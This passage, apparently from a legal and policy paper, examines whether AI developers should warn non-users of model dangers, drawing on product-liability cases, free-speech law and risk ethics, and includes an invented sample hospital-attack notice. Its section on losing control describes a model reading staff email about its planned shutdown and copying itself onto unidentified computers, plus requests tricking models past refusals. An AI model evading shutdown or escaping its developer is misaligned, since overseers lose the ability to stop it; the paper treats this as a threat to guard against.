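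An AI developer could send the same kind of notice whenever its tests show that a model can help a customer get past a firm's checks. The notice would not help at firms that do not check their orders, and an attacker could look for such a firm.

Public-health agencies need much more warning time and can do less with it. British regulators authorised the first Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus, which was exceptionally fast. Nobody can start developing a vaccine for a pathogen that a model might one day help someone design. A confidential briefing could still support precautions that work against many diseases, such as larger stocks of masks or more testing of waste water. Officials would need to know roughly which threats had become more likely and how confident the developer was, because they would have to request money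 for these precautions before anyone was ill.

### When the model is out of control

When a developer loses control of a model, its own staff are usually best placed to reduce the harm, since they can stop the model. The most urgent warning is therefore internal, from the person who notices something wrong to the person who can shut the system down. The agent in the Medicare case was an internal version without a public model's usual safeguards, so it endangered outsiders without any customer using it.

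A few outsiders could also help. The company that runs the data centre can disconnect machines. Other developers can check whether their own models behave the same way, and OpenAI's six incident reports of 16 September may help them do so. Security agencies can look for the model's activity on other networks if the developer tells them what to look for.

They need most of this information before anything goes wrong. If a data-centre manager has to ask who is allowed to order a shutdown, the model may have moved elsewhere before anyone answers. The developer also needs a channel to these people that the model cannot read. A model with access to staff email could read about a planned shutdown at the same time as the staff, much as an attacker can learn about a flaw from a public warning.

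If a model copied itself onto computers whose owners nobody could identify, the developer would not know whom to contact. It could ask the public to look for the model, but most people would not know how, so security companies would have to do nearly all the useful work. Ordinary people could back up their files and keep a written list of their medicines in case their hospital's computers failed. These are sensible precautions against any computer failure, but they would not help stop the model.

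## Writing the public warning and making it compulsory

A written list of medicines could help a patient during an attack on a hospital, though it would not stop the attack. Anyone who wants people to keep such a list must explain the danger to readers who have never heard of a frontier model. A legislature that requires every developer to give that explanation must also respect the constitutional limits on forcing companies to speak.

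### What makes a warning adequate

Product law has no fixed formula. Under comment i to § 2 of the Third Restatement, courts consider a warning's content, how easy it is to understand, how forceful its wording is and who is likely to read it. In *Pittman v. Upjohn* (1994), a case about a diabetes drug, the Tennessee Supreme Court gave a more practical list. A warning should indicate the scope of the danger and the seriousness of the harm, catch a careful person's attention, explain what could happen to someone who ignores it, and reach people by adequate means. For a general audience, this comes down to four tests:

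- It names the danger. Someone who buys a solvent knows what a solvent is, but a non-user may not know what an AI model does, so the warning has to describe what could happen to her.
- It conveys how severe and how likely the harm is. Product labels rarely give a probability. A member of the public hears about many remote dangers and needs some way to rank them.
- It says what to do. A user can at least put the product down, whereas a non-user needs a precaution that works without access to the product.
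- It reaches the audience. A label travels with the product, but a notice to non-users needs a route of its own.

A single missing word can make a warning inadequate. Carole MacDonald had a stroke at 26 after taking birth-control pills for nearly three years. The maker's label mentioned "abnormal blood clotting which can be fatal", but neither the label nor the accompanying booklet used the word "stroke". She testified that she would not have taken the pills if they had. In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), Massachusetts's highest court reinstated the jury's verdict for her, even though the wording followed federal requirements. Not every reader knows that a blood clot in the brain is a stroke. The phrase "critical cyber capability" is much further from everyday speech than "blood clotting", so a public warning that relied on it would probably be harder to understand.

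### Three current texts

Three texts from September 2026 are among the most prominent public statements about AI risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 with the model. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. None of them is a product label or was written mainly for non-users, so a low score here does not make them bad documents.

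| Test | OpenAI on Astra | Opus 5.5 system card | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the danger | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Conveys severity and likelihood | Severity only | Only as "low" | Severity only |
| Says what to do | For users only | No | For companies and governments |
| Reaches non-users | Mainly through the press | Hardly | Mainly through the press |

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. The September statement explains in one fairly plain sentence that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A non-technical reader could follow that, but would have to work out for herself that her hospital's system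 might be one of them.

She would learn less from the figures. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one in twelve of these requests therefore got past Astra's own refusals. This rate doesn't measure the chance of an attack, because OpenAI has other safeguards behind those refusals and most people never try such tricks. OpenAI gives no estimate of the chance of real harm. It includes a section on what the release means for users, where it says that safety checks may interrupt their work, but it has no equivalent section for people who don't use the product.

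The Opus 5.5 card is harder to follow. In its executive summary, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1 capabilities (relating to the synthesis of non-novel weapons)". Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had explained the same category much more clearly, as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic could easily have reused that explanation. The Opus 5.5 summary's paragraphs on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control also include no precautions that an outsider could take.

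Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "low". It raised the rating from "very low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes that its assessment "remains" low, so a reader could not tell from it that the company had recently become more worried. Even a reader who knew about the change could not tell from the two labels whether the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold. The reasoning is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), whose headings use similar terms, such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk report* (2026).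 At 400 words a page and 250 words a minute, it would take about five hours to read.

People also disagree about what such words mean. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers to interpret sentences from the UN climate panel's reports, which define "very likely" as more than 90%. Many readers gave a much lower figure, and putting the numbers next to the words brought answers closer to the panel's meaning. Two developers could both write "low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 10,000. For an event that would kill a million people, the first implies 10,000 expected deaths and the second 100.

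Amodei's essay gives the clearest picture of what might go wrong. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He does not give a probability for this scenario. He proposes independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. A reader who agrees could write to her representative, but that political step would not protect her from a botnet in the next year.

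### A model notice

The notice below covers an attack on hospital computers because there is something a patient can do about it.

> **This sample warning, "Attacks on hospital computers: how to prepare", is an illustration, and its developer, model, reviewers and figures are all invented.** Our AI model, Example-1, can find weak points in computer systems. Criminals could use it to shut down a hospital's computers, which could affect you even if you have never used AI. Our security staff estimate a 2% to 10% chance that criminals will use Example-1 to shut down a US hospital's computers for more than a day in the next 12 months. Outside reviewers at the Example Institute think the chance could be as high as 20%. We paid the reviewers but could not change their findings. The chance that it happens to your own hospital is much smaller. We block requests for help with breaking into computers,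 but our blocks sometimes fail, and we do not know how often criminals will get past them. We have told hospitals and software companies which programs to fix first, but we do not know how many hospitals have fixed theirs. Keep a paper list of your medicines, allergies and illnesses, and take it with you to hospital. Your pharmacist can help you write it. In an emergency, call 911 as usual. Do not delay treatment because of this notice. We will update this notice on 1 March 2028, or earlier if the danger or our advice changes.

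The notice separates the chance of an attack from the reader's own risk because people could easily confuse them. Suppose an attack shut down hospitals serving 500,000 of the country's 340 million people. If the chance of such an attack were 2% to 10%, the average person's chance of living in the affected area would be between 1 in 34,000 and 1 in 6,800. Most people there would not need a hospital that day. The risk justifies spending ten minutes on a list that is useful in any emergency, but not avoiding hospitals, so the notice tells readers not to delay treatment.

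The range is wide because there is no long record of such attacks to count. A developer should say who made the estimate and report any serious disagreement instead of just averaging the estimates. For example, Anthropic had earlier argued that the catastrophic risk from one of its models automating research was very low. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, said the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. That does not mean METR thought the risk was high, but a reader who saw only "very low" would have missed the disagreement.

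Readers also need to know what outside reviewers checked and on what terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, though Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions METR's testing just before the company's own alignment results, so a reader could easily assume that METR had checked those results too. In its summary of that testing, METR (2026) states that it did not assess the model's alignment and that Anthropic had a chance to edit the text.

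### When to send it, and how

A developer should send a public notice only when it has learned of a danger that substantially changes the risk to outsiders and when ordinary people can do something useful about that danger. Astra's Critical rating would meet the first condition, and the paper list would arguably meet the second. A finding that a model could help with a pathogen would normally fail the second, so the developer should brief officials and DNA-synthesis firms instead.

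A new model should not trigger a notice by itself. If five developers each released four models a year and sent a notice with every one, people would get a notice about every two and a half weeks, mostly repeating the same advice. If 100 million people spent a minute on each, the 20 notices would take up about 33 million hours a year. It would be better to send one joint notice a year for each hazard, with extra notices only when the advice changes. The public needs to know about the danger to hospitals but has little need to know which company's model is responsible. Each developer could publish that detail on its own website.

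The warning should describe events in the reader's life and leave out terms such as "frontier", "capability threshold" and "CB-1". A developer can test a draft on people who have never used the product by asking them what might happen, how likely it is and what they would do. If many say they would stay away from hospital, the developer should rewrite the warning. Translators should work from the tested version, so that confusing phrases are fixed before they are translated.

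Pharmacies and clinics would be good places to hand out this notice, since people collecting medicines can write the list on the spot. A national cybersecurity agency could publish it online, where journalists would find it. Sending an emergency alert to every phone would be a mistake, because nobody needs to act within minutes and such alerts cause anxiety, as Hawaii's false missile alert showed.

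A company's lawyers will probably be most tempted to make the warning too vague. "AI may pose serious risks to society" is hard to prove wrong, but nobody can act on it. Too much detail can help attackers, as in the hospital hypothetical. OpenAI balanced these risks reasonably well in September. It disclosed that Astra had found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test and that OpenAI was reporting them to the maintainers, but it did not explain how the flaws worked.

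An alarming notice can also read like an advertisement, because a model that can break into well-protected systems is one a security company would want to buy. OpenAI's statement that Astra is dangerous also mentions the model's perfect score on one hacking benchmark and how efficiently it works. Amodei's essay met the same suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern might be genuine but points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the common readings of Amodei's essay.

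A developer cannot remove its commercial interest, but it can leave benchmark scores, comparisons with rivals and product links out of the notice. A notice checked and issued by a public agency would be even more credible.

### What the law already requires developers to publish

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish their framework for managing catastrophic risk and include summaries of their risk assessments in the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security or the public. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or to an appropriate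 authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Amodei has cited the revenue thresholds in both laws as a way to spare smaller companies, according to Lawfare, but startups dispute that they do. The dates and thresholds in Illinois's SB 315 may differ, so a developer that operates there should check the final text.

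In the European Union, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

| Rule | Timing | What the public can read | What goes to officials |
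|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risk from the developer's own use |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Incident reports |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; the duties behind it applied from August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full safety framework, model reports and serious incidents |

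None of these three requires a developer to send anything to non-users or suggest precautions to them. As with the Toxics Release Inventory, people have to look for the documents, and they may find more than one from the same developer. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and complains that the company now makes one submission for the law and a different one "for real".

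A legislature could improve matters at little expense by requiring each report to open with a one-page summary, with headings like those in the model notice and a plain statement when there is nothing for the public to do. Anthropic is asking for different legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles, none of which is a notice to the public: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace of development. Amodei does want any federal law to leave states mostly free to go further, which would let a state require a public notice.

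### How far a government can compel a warning

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies say things. Courts allow many compelled disclosures about products and services under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could make him mention the costs, since this was "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about his services. Such a requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate interest (in that case, preventing deception), and it must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

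In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court applied *Zauderer* narrowly. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the law was probably unconstitutional. *Zauderer* did not cover the notice because it described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. A rule requiring unlicensed clinics to disclose that they were unlicensed also failed, because the state had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice was too burdensome. Justice Thomas added that the Court was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible".

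The Ninth Circuit's *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023) is the case closest to the AI problem. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified glyphosate, a weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic, which triggered a warning requirement under California's Proposition 65. The US Environmental Protection Agency and most other regulators disagreed. California then proposed a warning that mentioned both views. The court blocked the requirement by two votes to one, holding that even this version was not purely factual and uncontroversial. Each statement might be true, but together they would suggest that glyphosate was dangerous, and scientists had not settled whether it was. The majority also noted that California could itself tell people about glyphosate. Judge Schroeder, dissenting, would have let the trial court consider the latest wording first.

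Suppose a state orders every frontier developer to tell the public: "Experts estimate a 1% to 10% chance that AI models will cause a catastrophe within ten years." The developer has a strong argument that this warning should fail for the same reasons as the glyphosate warning. Experts' estimates differ by large factors, nobody has a tested method for producing the number, and even a developer and its chosen reviewer can disagree about whether the evidence supports a rating. Adding a sentence about the disagreement did not save the glyphosate warning. The developer would also cite *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), where the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule requiring online businesses to assess and report on the risk of children seeing harmful content. And unlike the disclosure in *Zauderer*, a notice to people who do not use the product does not correct a misleading advertisement.

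The state's best answer is to drop the experts' estimate and require each developer to report its own findings. Glyphosate's makers denied that it caused cancer, but OpenAI itself announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, so requiring it to repeat this to the people at risk would not make it endorse someone else's opinion. The test results, the safeguards and the date of the next update are also facts about the company's own product. The state could argue that the notice resembles the nuclear booklets and pipeline mailings that companies already send to non-users, and that it belongs with the safety warnings that *NIFLA* left in place. It could distinguish *NetChoice* because the rule in that case asked businesses to judge lawful speech, whereas this one concerns hacking and weapons.

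The state would probably lose if the compulsory warning had to give the experts' estimate, but it has a reasonable chance if the warning gives the developer's own findings. The Ninth Circuit's view matters most because most leading developers are in California, though other federal appeals courts do not have to follow it.

A law that required developers to publish only their own findings would give them a reason to avoid reaching alarming conclusions or to soften them with words like "low". California's prohibition on misleading statements would help only if an outsider could show that the rating was wrong. The state could reduce the problem by requiring developers to publish specified test results, which are harder to soften, and by issuing the overall risk estimate in its own name. The First Amendment does not prevent a government from giving its own opinion.

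## Judging whether a warning is enough

Even a clear warning sent to the right people usually does not end a maker's responsibility to an injured user if the maker could reasonably have made the product safer. The case for this rule is even stronger when an AI developer's model injures someone who never used it.

### The tire with a good label

A 16-inch tire exploded and injured Roberto Martinez while he was mounting it on a 16.5-inch rim. The tire had a label warning mechanics never to mount it on a rim of that size, with a picture of a worker flying through the air. Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tire off the same rim and assumed the sizes matched.

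In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), Martinez argued that Goodrich, the maker, should have used a stronger bead, the ring of wire that holds a tire to its rim. He did not complain about the label. Competitors had adopted a stronger bead by the early 1980s, and Goodrich followed in 1991, a year after it made the tire in this case. A majority of the Texas Supreme Court upheld his compensation.

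Goodrich had relied on comment j to § 402A, under which a product that is safe if people follow its warning is not defective. The court preferred comment l to § 2 of the Third Restatement, under which warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design." If a warning would leave much of a danger in place, a maker that can reasonably design the danger out of its product must do so.

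The dissenting justices thought this clear warning made the tire reasonably safe as a matter of law. The majority replied that the label was one factor for the jury to weigh. *Remove Child Before Washing*, a 2021 article for South Carolina lawyers, describes an "obvious conflict" between the two comments, so claimants in other states should check which one their state follows.

Comment l gives three reasons why warnings fail: people may not receive them, may not pay attention, or may not care enough to obey. Non-users also have no product to handle more carefully. Unlike a mechanic given an instruction about rims, a stroke patient cannot follow an instruction about a model that a criminal is using. This also supports the preference in cases like *Quinn* for claims about the product itself.

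In the drafters' illustration, a garbage collector is in a position close to a non-user's. He loses his balance on a moving truck, and the compactor severs his foot. There was a warning in large red letters to keep feet away, but he could not obey it while he was falling.

A safer design for an AI model might mean stronger refusals, identity checks before the model helps with hacking, or a narrower release. The claimant would have to show that the change does more good than harm. For example, a filter that refused every question about breaking into computers would also obstruct the hospital's own security staff.

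Under comment l, an adequate warning will "normally" be sufficient if no safer design is reasonably possible, which also helps the developer. That is fair to a user, who can decline the product, but the warning does not reduce the patient's danger. Courts rarely reach the remaining question of whether anyone should release such a model. In Texas, a product with no safer alternative is not unreasonably dangerous as a matter of law. Comment e to § 2 leaves open liability for an extremely dangerous product with almost no social value, but a frontier model is far too useful to qualify.

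### Knowing about a danger is not accepting it

A developer that has warned the public may also plead assumption of risk, the defence that a person knowingly and voluntarily accepted a danger. Some states have abolished it as a separate defence to negligence. Where it survives, it should usually fail against a non-user, who may know of the danger but have no reasonable way to avoid it. In Marshall v. Ranne (1974), the Texas Supreme Court rejected the defence against a man bitten by a neighbour's hog that he knew was vicious, because his only alternative to risking an attack was to stay inside his house.

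Paul Marshall's neighbour, John Ranne, let a vicious boar roam. It had charged Marshall ten or twelve times and trapped him in his outhouse several times. One day in 1970, Marshall looked for the boar, did not see it and set off for his truck. The boar attacked him and bit his hand. A jury found that he had voluntarily exposed himself to the risk.

The Texas Supreme Court disagreed in *Marshall v. Ranne*, in an opinion by Justice Pope (1974). Marshall could either stay confined to his house or risk an attack by the boar, and Pope did not consider that a free choice. He relied on § 496E of the Restatement (Second), under which a person does not accept a risk voluntarily if the defendant's wrongful conduct has left him no reasonable way to avert harm or exercise a right. The Texas Court of Civil Appeals (1972) had already quoted the drafters' explanation that a defendant who forces someone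 to choose between two evils cannot use that choice against him.

Pope also quoted an earlier case about a landlord who had left a hole in a porch where a tenant's nine-year-old daughter played. The landlord's duty to the girl was "not fully discharged when she learned of the danger." That sentence is useful to a non-user whom a developer has warned but not protected.

The stroke patient in the hospital hypothetical never read a warning, so she did not accept the risk. Even if she had read one, she would still have needed a hospital. The model notice in the previous section tells people to seek treatment as usual, so a developer could hardly argue that someone who followed that advice consented to the risk.

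Someone who could easily have avoided the danger is in a weaker position. Pope distinguished the case of a man who could have escaped a known danger by moving a short distance. A hospital looks more like that man if it received the private message, could have disconnected the backup program in an afternoon, and did nothing. A jury might hold that inaction against the hospital, but the patient did not make the decision.

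Users face a related defence. The treatise writer David Owen, quoted in In Compliance Magazine, would ordinarily deny recovery to a user who ignores a warning of an evident danger, unless the maker could simply have designed the danger out. This defence does not fit a non-user, who has no product to misuse. Even if she defeats these defences, she must still prove her claim, and § 496E helps her only if the developer's conduct was wrongful.

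### When may anyone impose a risk?

Liability law mostly determines who pays after an injury. A developer also has to ask whether it is justified in exposing strangers to the danger.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) presumes that people have a right not to have others put their health or property at risk, then looks for the conditions that override that right. Risk analysts usually ask whether the total benefits exceed the total risks, but that allows a company to endanger one person for another's profit.

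Requiring everyone's actual consent would go too far the other way. Each resident of a town could veto every other resident's car, and the result would be what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". He therefore builds up a rule in steps:

- A risk is acceptable if it brings the exposed person a greater benefit.
- It is also acceptable if people exchange similar risks to their mutual advantage, as drivers do.
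- The exchange can be indirect. I may live near a factory whose product you use, while you live near one whose product I use.
- The whole system must be fair as well as advantageous to each person. Otherwise one class could do all the dangerous work for a tiny share of the gains.

Hansson calls his rule a preliminary proposal, and it does not specify how to measure a fair share. Even so, a warning alone does little to satisfy it. The stroke patient may benefit from frontier AI, perhaps through better medicines, but a notice does not add to those benefits or reduce her risk. A safeguard would do more because it would reduce the risk, and so would compensation because it would give her part of the gains.

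In his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, the contractualist T. M. Scanlon also holds that an institution is legitimate only if its defenders can justify it to each person it affects, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. He tests the idea on a town that has to move hazardous waste. Some chemicals will escape and may damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people who are outdoors. Officials fence the sites, wet the waste down, cover the trucks and warn residents through newspapers, mailings, broadcasts and sound trucks.

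Two people are hurt anyway: a man who never hears the warnings and goes for his usual walk, and a woman who hears them but climbs the fence to see what is happening. Scanlon thinks the officials have "done enough" for both, because reaching the man would have been inordinately expensive and the woman had a real choice under good conditions.

For Scanlon, whether the woman has a right to complain depends on how good a position the officials put her in before she chose. She does not lose that right simply by choosing the risk.

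The warnings matter in his example because residents can stay indoors, the officials have taken many other precautions, and leaving the waste in place would eventually contaminate the town's water. A developer that posts a notice about a possible pandemic cannot offer people a comparable way to protect themselves. It would have to justify itself to each person by its safeguards and by what that person stands to gain, and the warning would add very little to that justification.

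In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2007), Alex Voorhoeve changes the example so that the officials must choose between two campaigns. One reaches everybody with a standard warning, but it only makes one curious woman want to visit the site. The other uses vivid pictures that would keep her away, but it costs more per leaflet and misses one man who is out walking. Voorhoeve expects most people to protect the man, because he could not avoid the harm by choosing well.

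Voorhoeve argues that Scanlon cannot explain this preference. Scanlon values the standard warning because it helps people in general, but Voorhoeve judges it by whether it improves this woman's chances, which it does not. On his view, a developer should give priority to people who cannot protect themselves and should not count a warning as a benefit to someone it does not help.

### Is it better to know?

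Telling people about a danger may respect them even when they can do nothing about it. A company that conceals a risk because the public might panic treats adults as unfit to hear the truth. Scanlon observes that people value having a choice partly because being denied one can imply that they are incompetent. The same point extends fairly naturally to information. People who know about a risk can also ask questions and, if it injures them, work out whom to sue. These are good reasons not to conceal a danger, but they do not show that disclosure is enough, because a developer that respected people would also try to keep them safe.

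Knowing about a risk you have no power to refuse can also be a burden. Marshall had to look around for the boar before every move because his neighbour had not contained it, but looking around at least gave him some protection. A notice about an engineered pandemic would worry most readers without helping them protect themselves, and someone might later tell them that they had known the risk. The sensible response is to publish the information where people can look it up, and never to treat receiving it as agreement to the risk.

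The best reason to warn people who cannot act on a warning alone is that they may be able to refuse the risk together, through voting, regulation or protest. Refusal has to be collective because, as Hansson argues, giving each person a veto over risks would lead to a stalemate. People also need to know what the risks are to judge whether a system of risk is fair.

This political reason has limits beyond the difficulty of proving an individual claim. A patient in France cannot vote for the legislators who regulate a Californian developer. Companies also publish California's transparency reports when they release the model, so the public can only object to a decision already made. Publishing the main test results and planned safeguards a few months earlier would give regulators and protesters a chance to change that decision.

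### Candour as evidence

A developer's lawyers may dislike candid warnings because a warning can later prove that the company knew about the danger. In 1972, a tire-makers' association discussed reports of mechanics mounting tires on the wrong rims and approved a cautionary statement. The Martinez family's expert later relied on the minutes to show what Goodrich's predecessors had known. He also relied on a 1976 company test whose stated purpose was to produce evidence for lawsuits, and in which a mismatched tire was expected to explode.

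According to Marshall, Ranne visited him in hospital and said, "I knew the bugger was mean." The court cited the remark when it refused to reconsider its ruling against Ranne.

Not warning people gives a company less legal protection than its lawyers may hope. The jury declined to find that Ranne knew his boar was vicious, only that he should have known, and that was enough to make him liable. A claimant's lawyers can also demand the company's test results whether or not it warned anyone. Knowing about a danger does not automatically lead to punitive damages, either. An appeals court struck out the punitive damages against Goodrich because it found no evidence of gross negligence.

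Developers still have an incentive not to be candid, and it depends on how well the warning works. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack would lead to a $100 million claim, and that warning anyone would give claimants better evidence, raising the developer's chance of losing in court from 30% to 45%.

| | Chance of attack | Chance of losing in court | Expected liability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
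| Silence | 10% | 30% | $3 million |
| Private warning to hospitals | 6% | 45% | $2.7 million |
| General public warning | 9.9% | 45% | About $4.5 million |

Warning the hospitals makes the evidence less favorable to the developer, but it prevents enough attacks that the developer still gains overall. Warning the public prevents almost no attacks, so the developer ends up worse off.

Courts could change the incentive by making silence more expensive. If a developer that concealed a known danger lost 60% of the time, silence would cost it $6 million on average, more than either warning would. *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* defends the presumption of causation on similar grounds. The change would also lead to more of the excessive warnings that Henderson and Twerski criticised.

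Another option is to limit the use of warnings as evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 already prevents claimants from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. It would cover a notice that the developer sent to hospitals after the July attack, but not one it sent in May. State rules vary, and California's highest court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version does not apply to strict liability claims. A legislature could extend this protection to the May notice and still let claimants use the tests and emails behind it.

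A safe harbour is riskier, because its conditions may be too easy to meet. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield developers from liability for "critical harms". PPC Land (2026) reports that a developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before release. OpenAI supported the bill (Tolomia, 2026), but experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, which would require a public safety plan and incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children.

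SB 3444 would largely reverse comment l for the worst accidents. A developer that carelessly left out a cheap safeguard could escape liability by publishing documents, as long as it was not reckless. Because the documents must be published before release, the condition does not encourage developers to warn about dangers they discover later. The safe harbor in *Ramsey* was much better, because a manufacturer earned it by warning an employer that had a legal duty to act. A safe harbor for AI developers should require reasonable safeguards and prompt notice to whoever can act on it.

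### Ten million dollars, spent two ways

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 2% chance that criminals will use a model in the next year for an attack causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $200 million. The developer has $10 million to spend on either a public warning or a better safeguard.

| | Public warning | Safeguard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million |
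| Cut in expected harm | 1% | 20% |
| Harm avoided | $2 million | $40 million |
| **Net benefit** | **−$8 million** | **+$30 million** |

The developer should buy the safeguard. Its 20% estimate could be badly wrong without changing the decision, since the safeguard pays for itself at 5% and matches the warning at 1%. The safeguard also protects people who would never have seen a warning.

A warning can still be worth its cost after the developer buys the safeguard. The safeguard leaves $160 million of expected harm, so a warning that cuts this by a further 1% is worth $1.6 million. That easily justifies spending $200,000 to contact hospitals directly, but not $10 million on a publicity campaign. The developer should compare what each additional dollar achieves, and a cheap warning to the right people will often be worth adding to the safeguard.

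Sometimes the warning should go out before the safeguard is ready. If the expected harm is spread evenly over the year and the safeguard takes six months to build, half the harm, or $100 million, occurs during those six months. A developer that runs its model as an online service can withdraw it in the meantime, but criminals will still have any attack code they have already copied. In that case, the hospitals need the warning immediately, because only they can disconnect the vulnerable program.

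The same is true during an incident, when a victim may be able to fix the vulnerability within hours. It is also true of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot add a safeguard to copies on other people's computers, so a warning may be all it can still offer. The developer should therefore test such a model especially carefully before releasing it.
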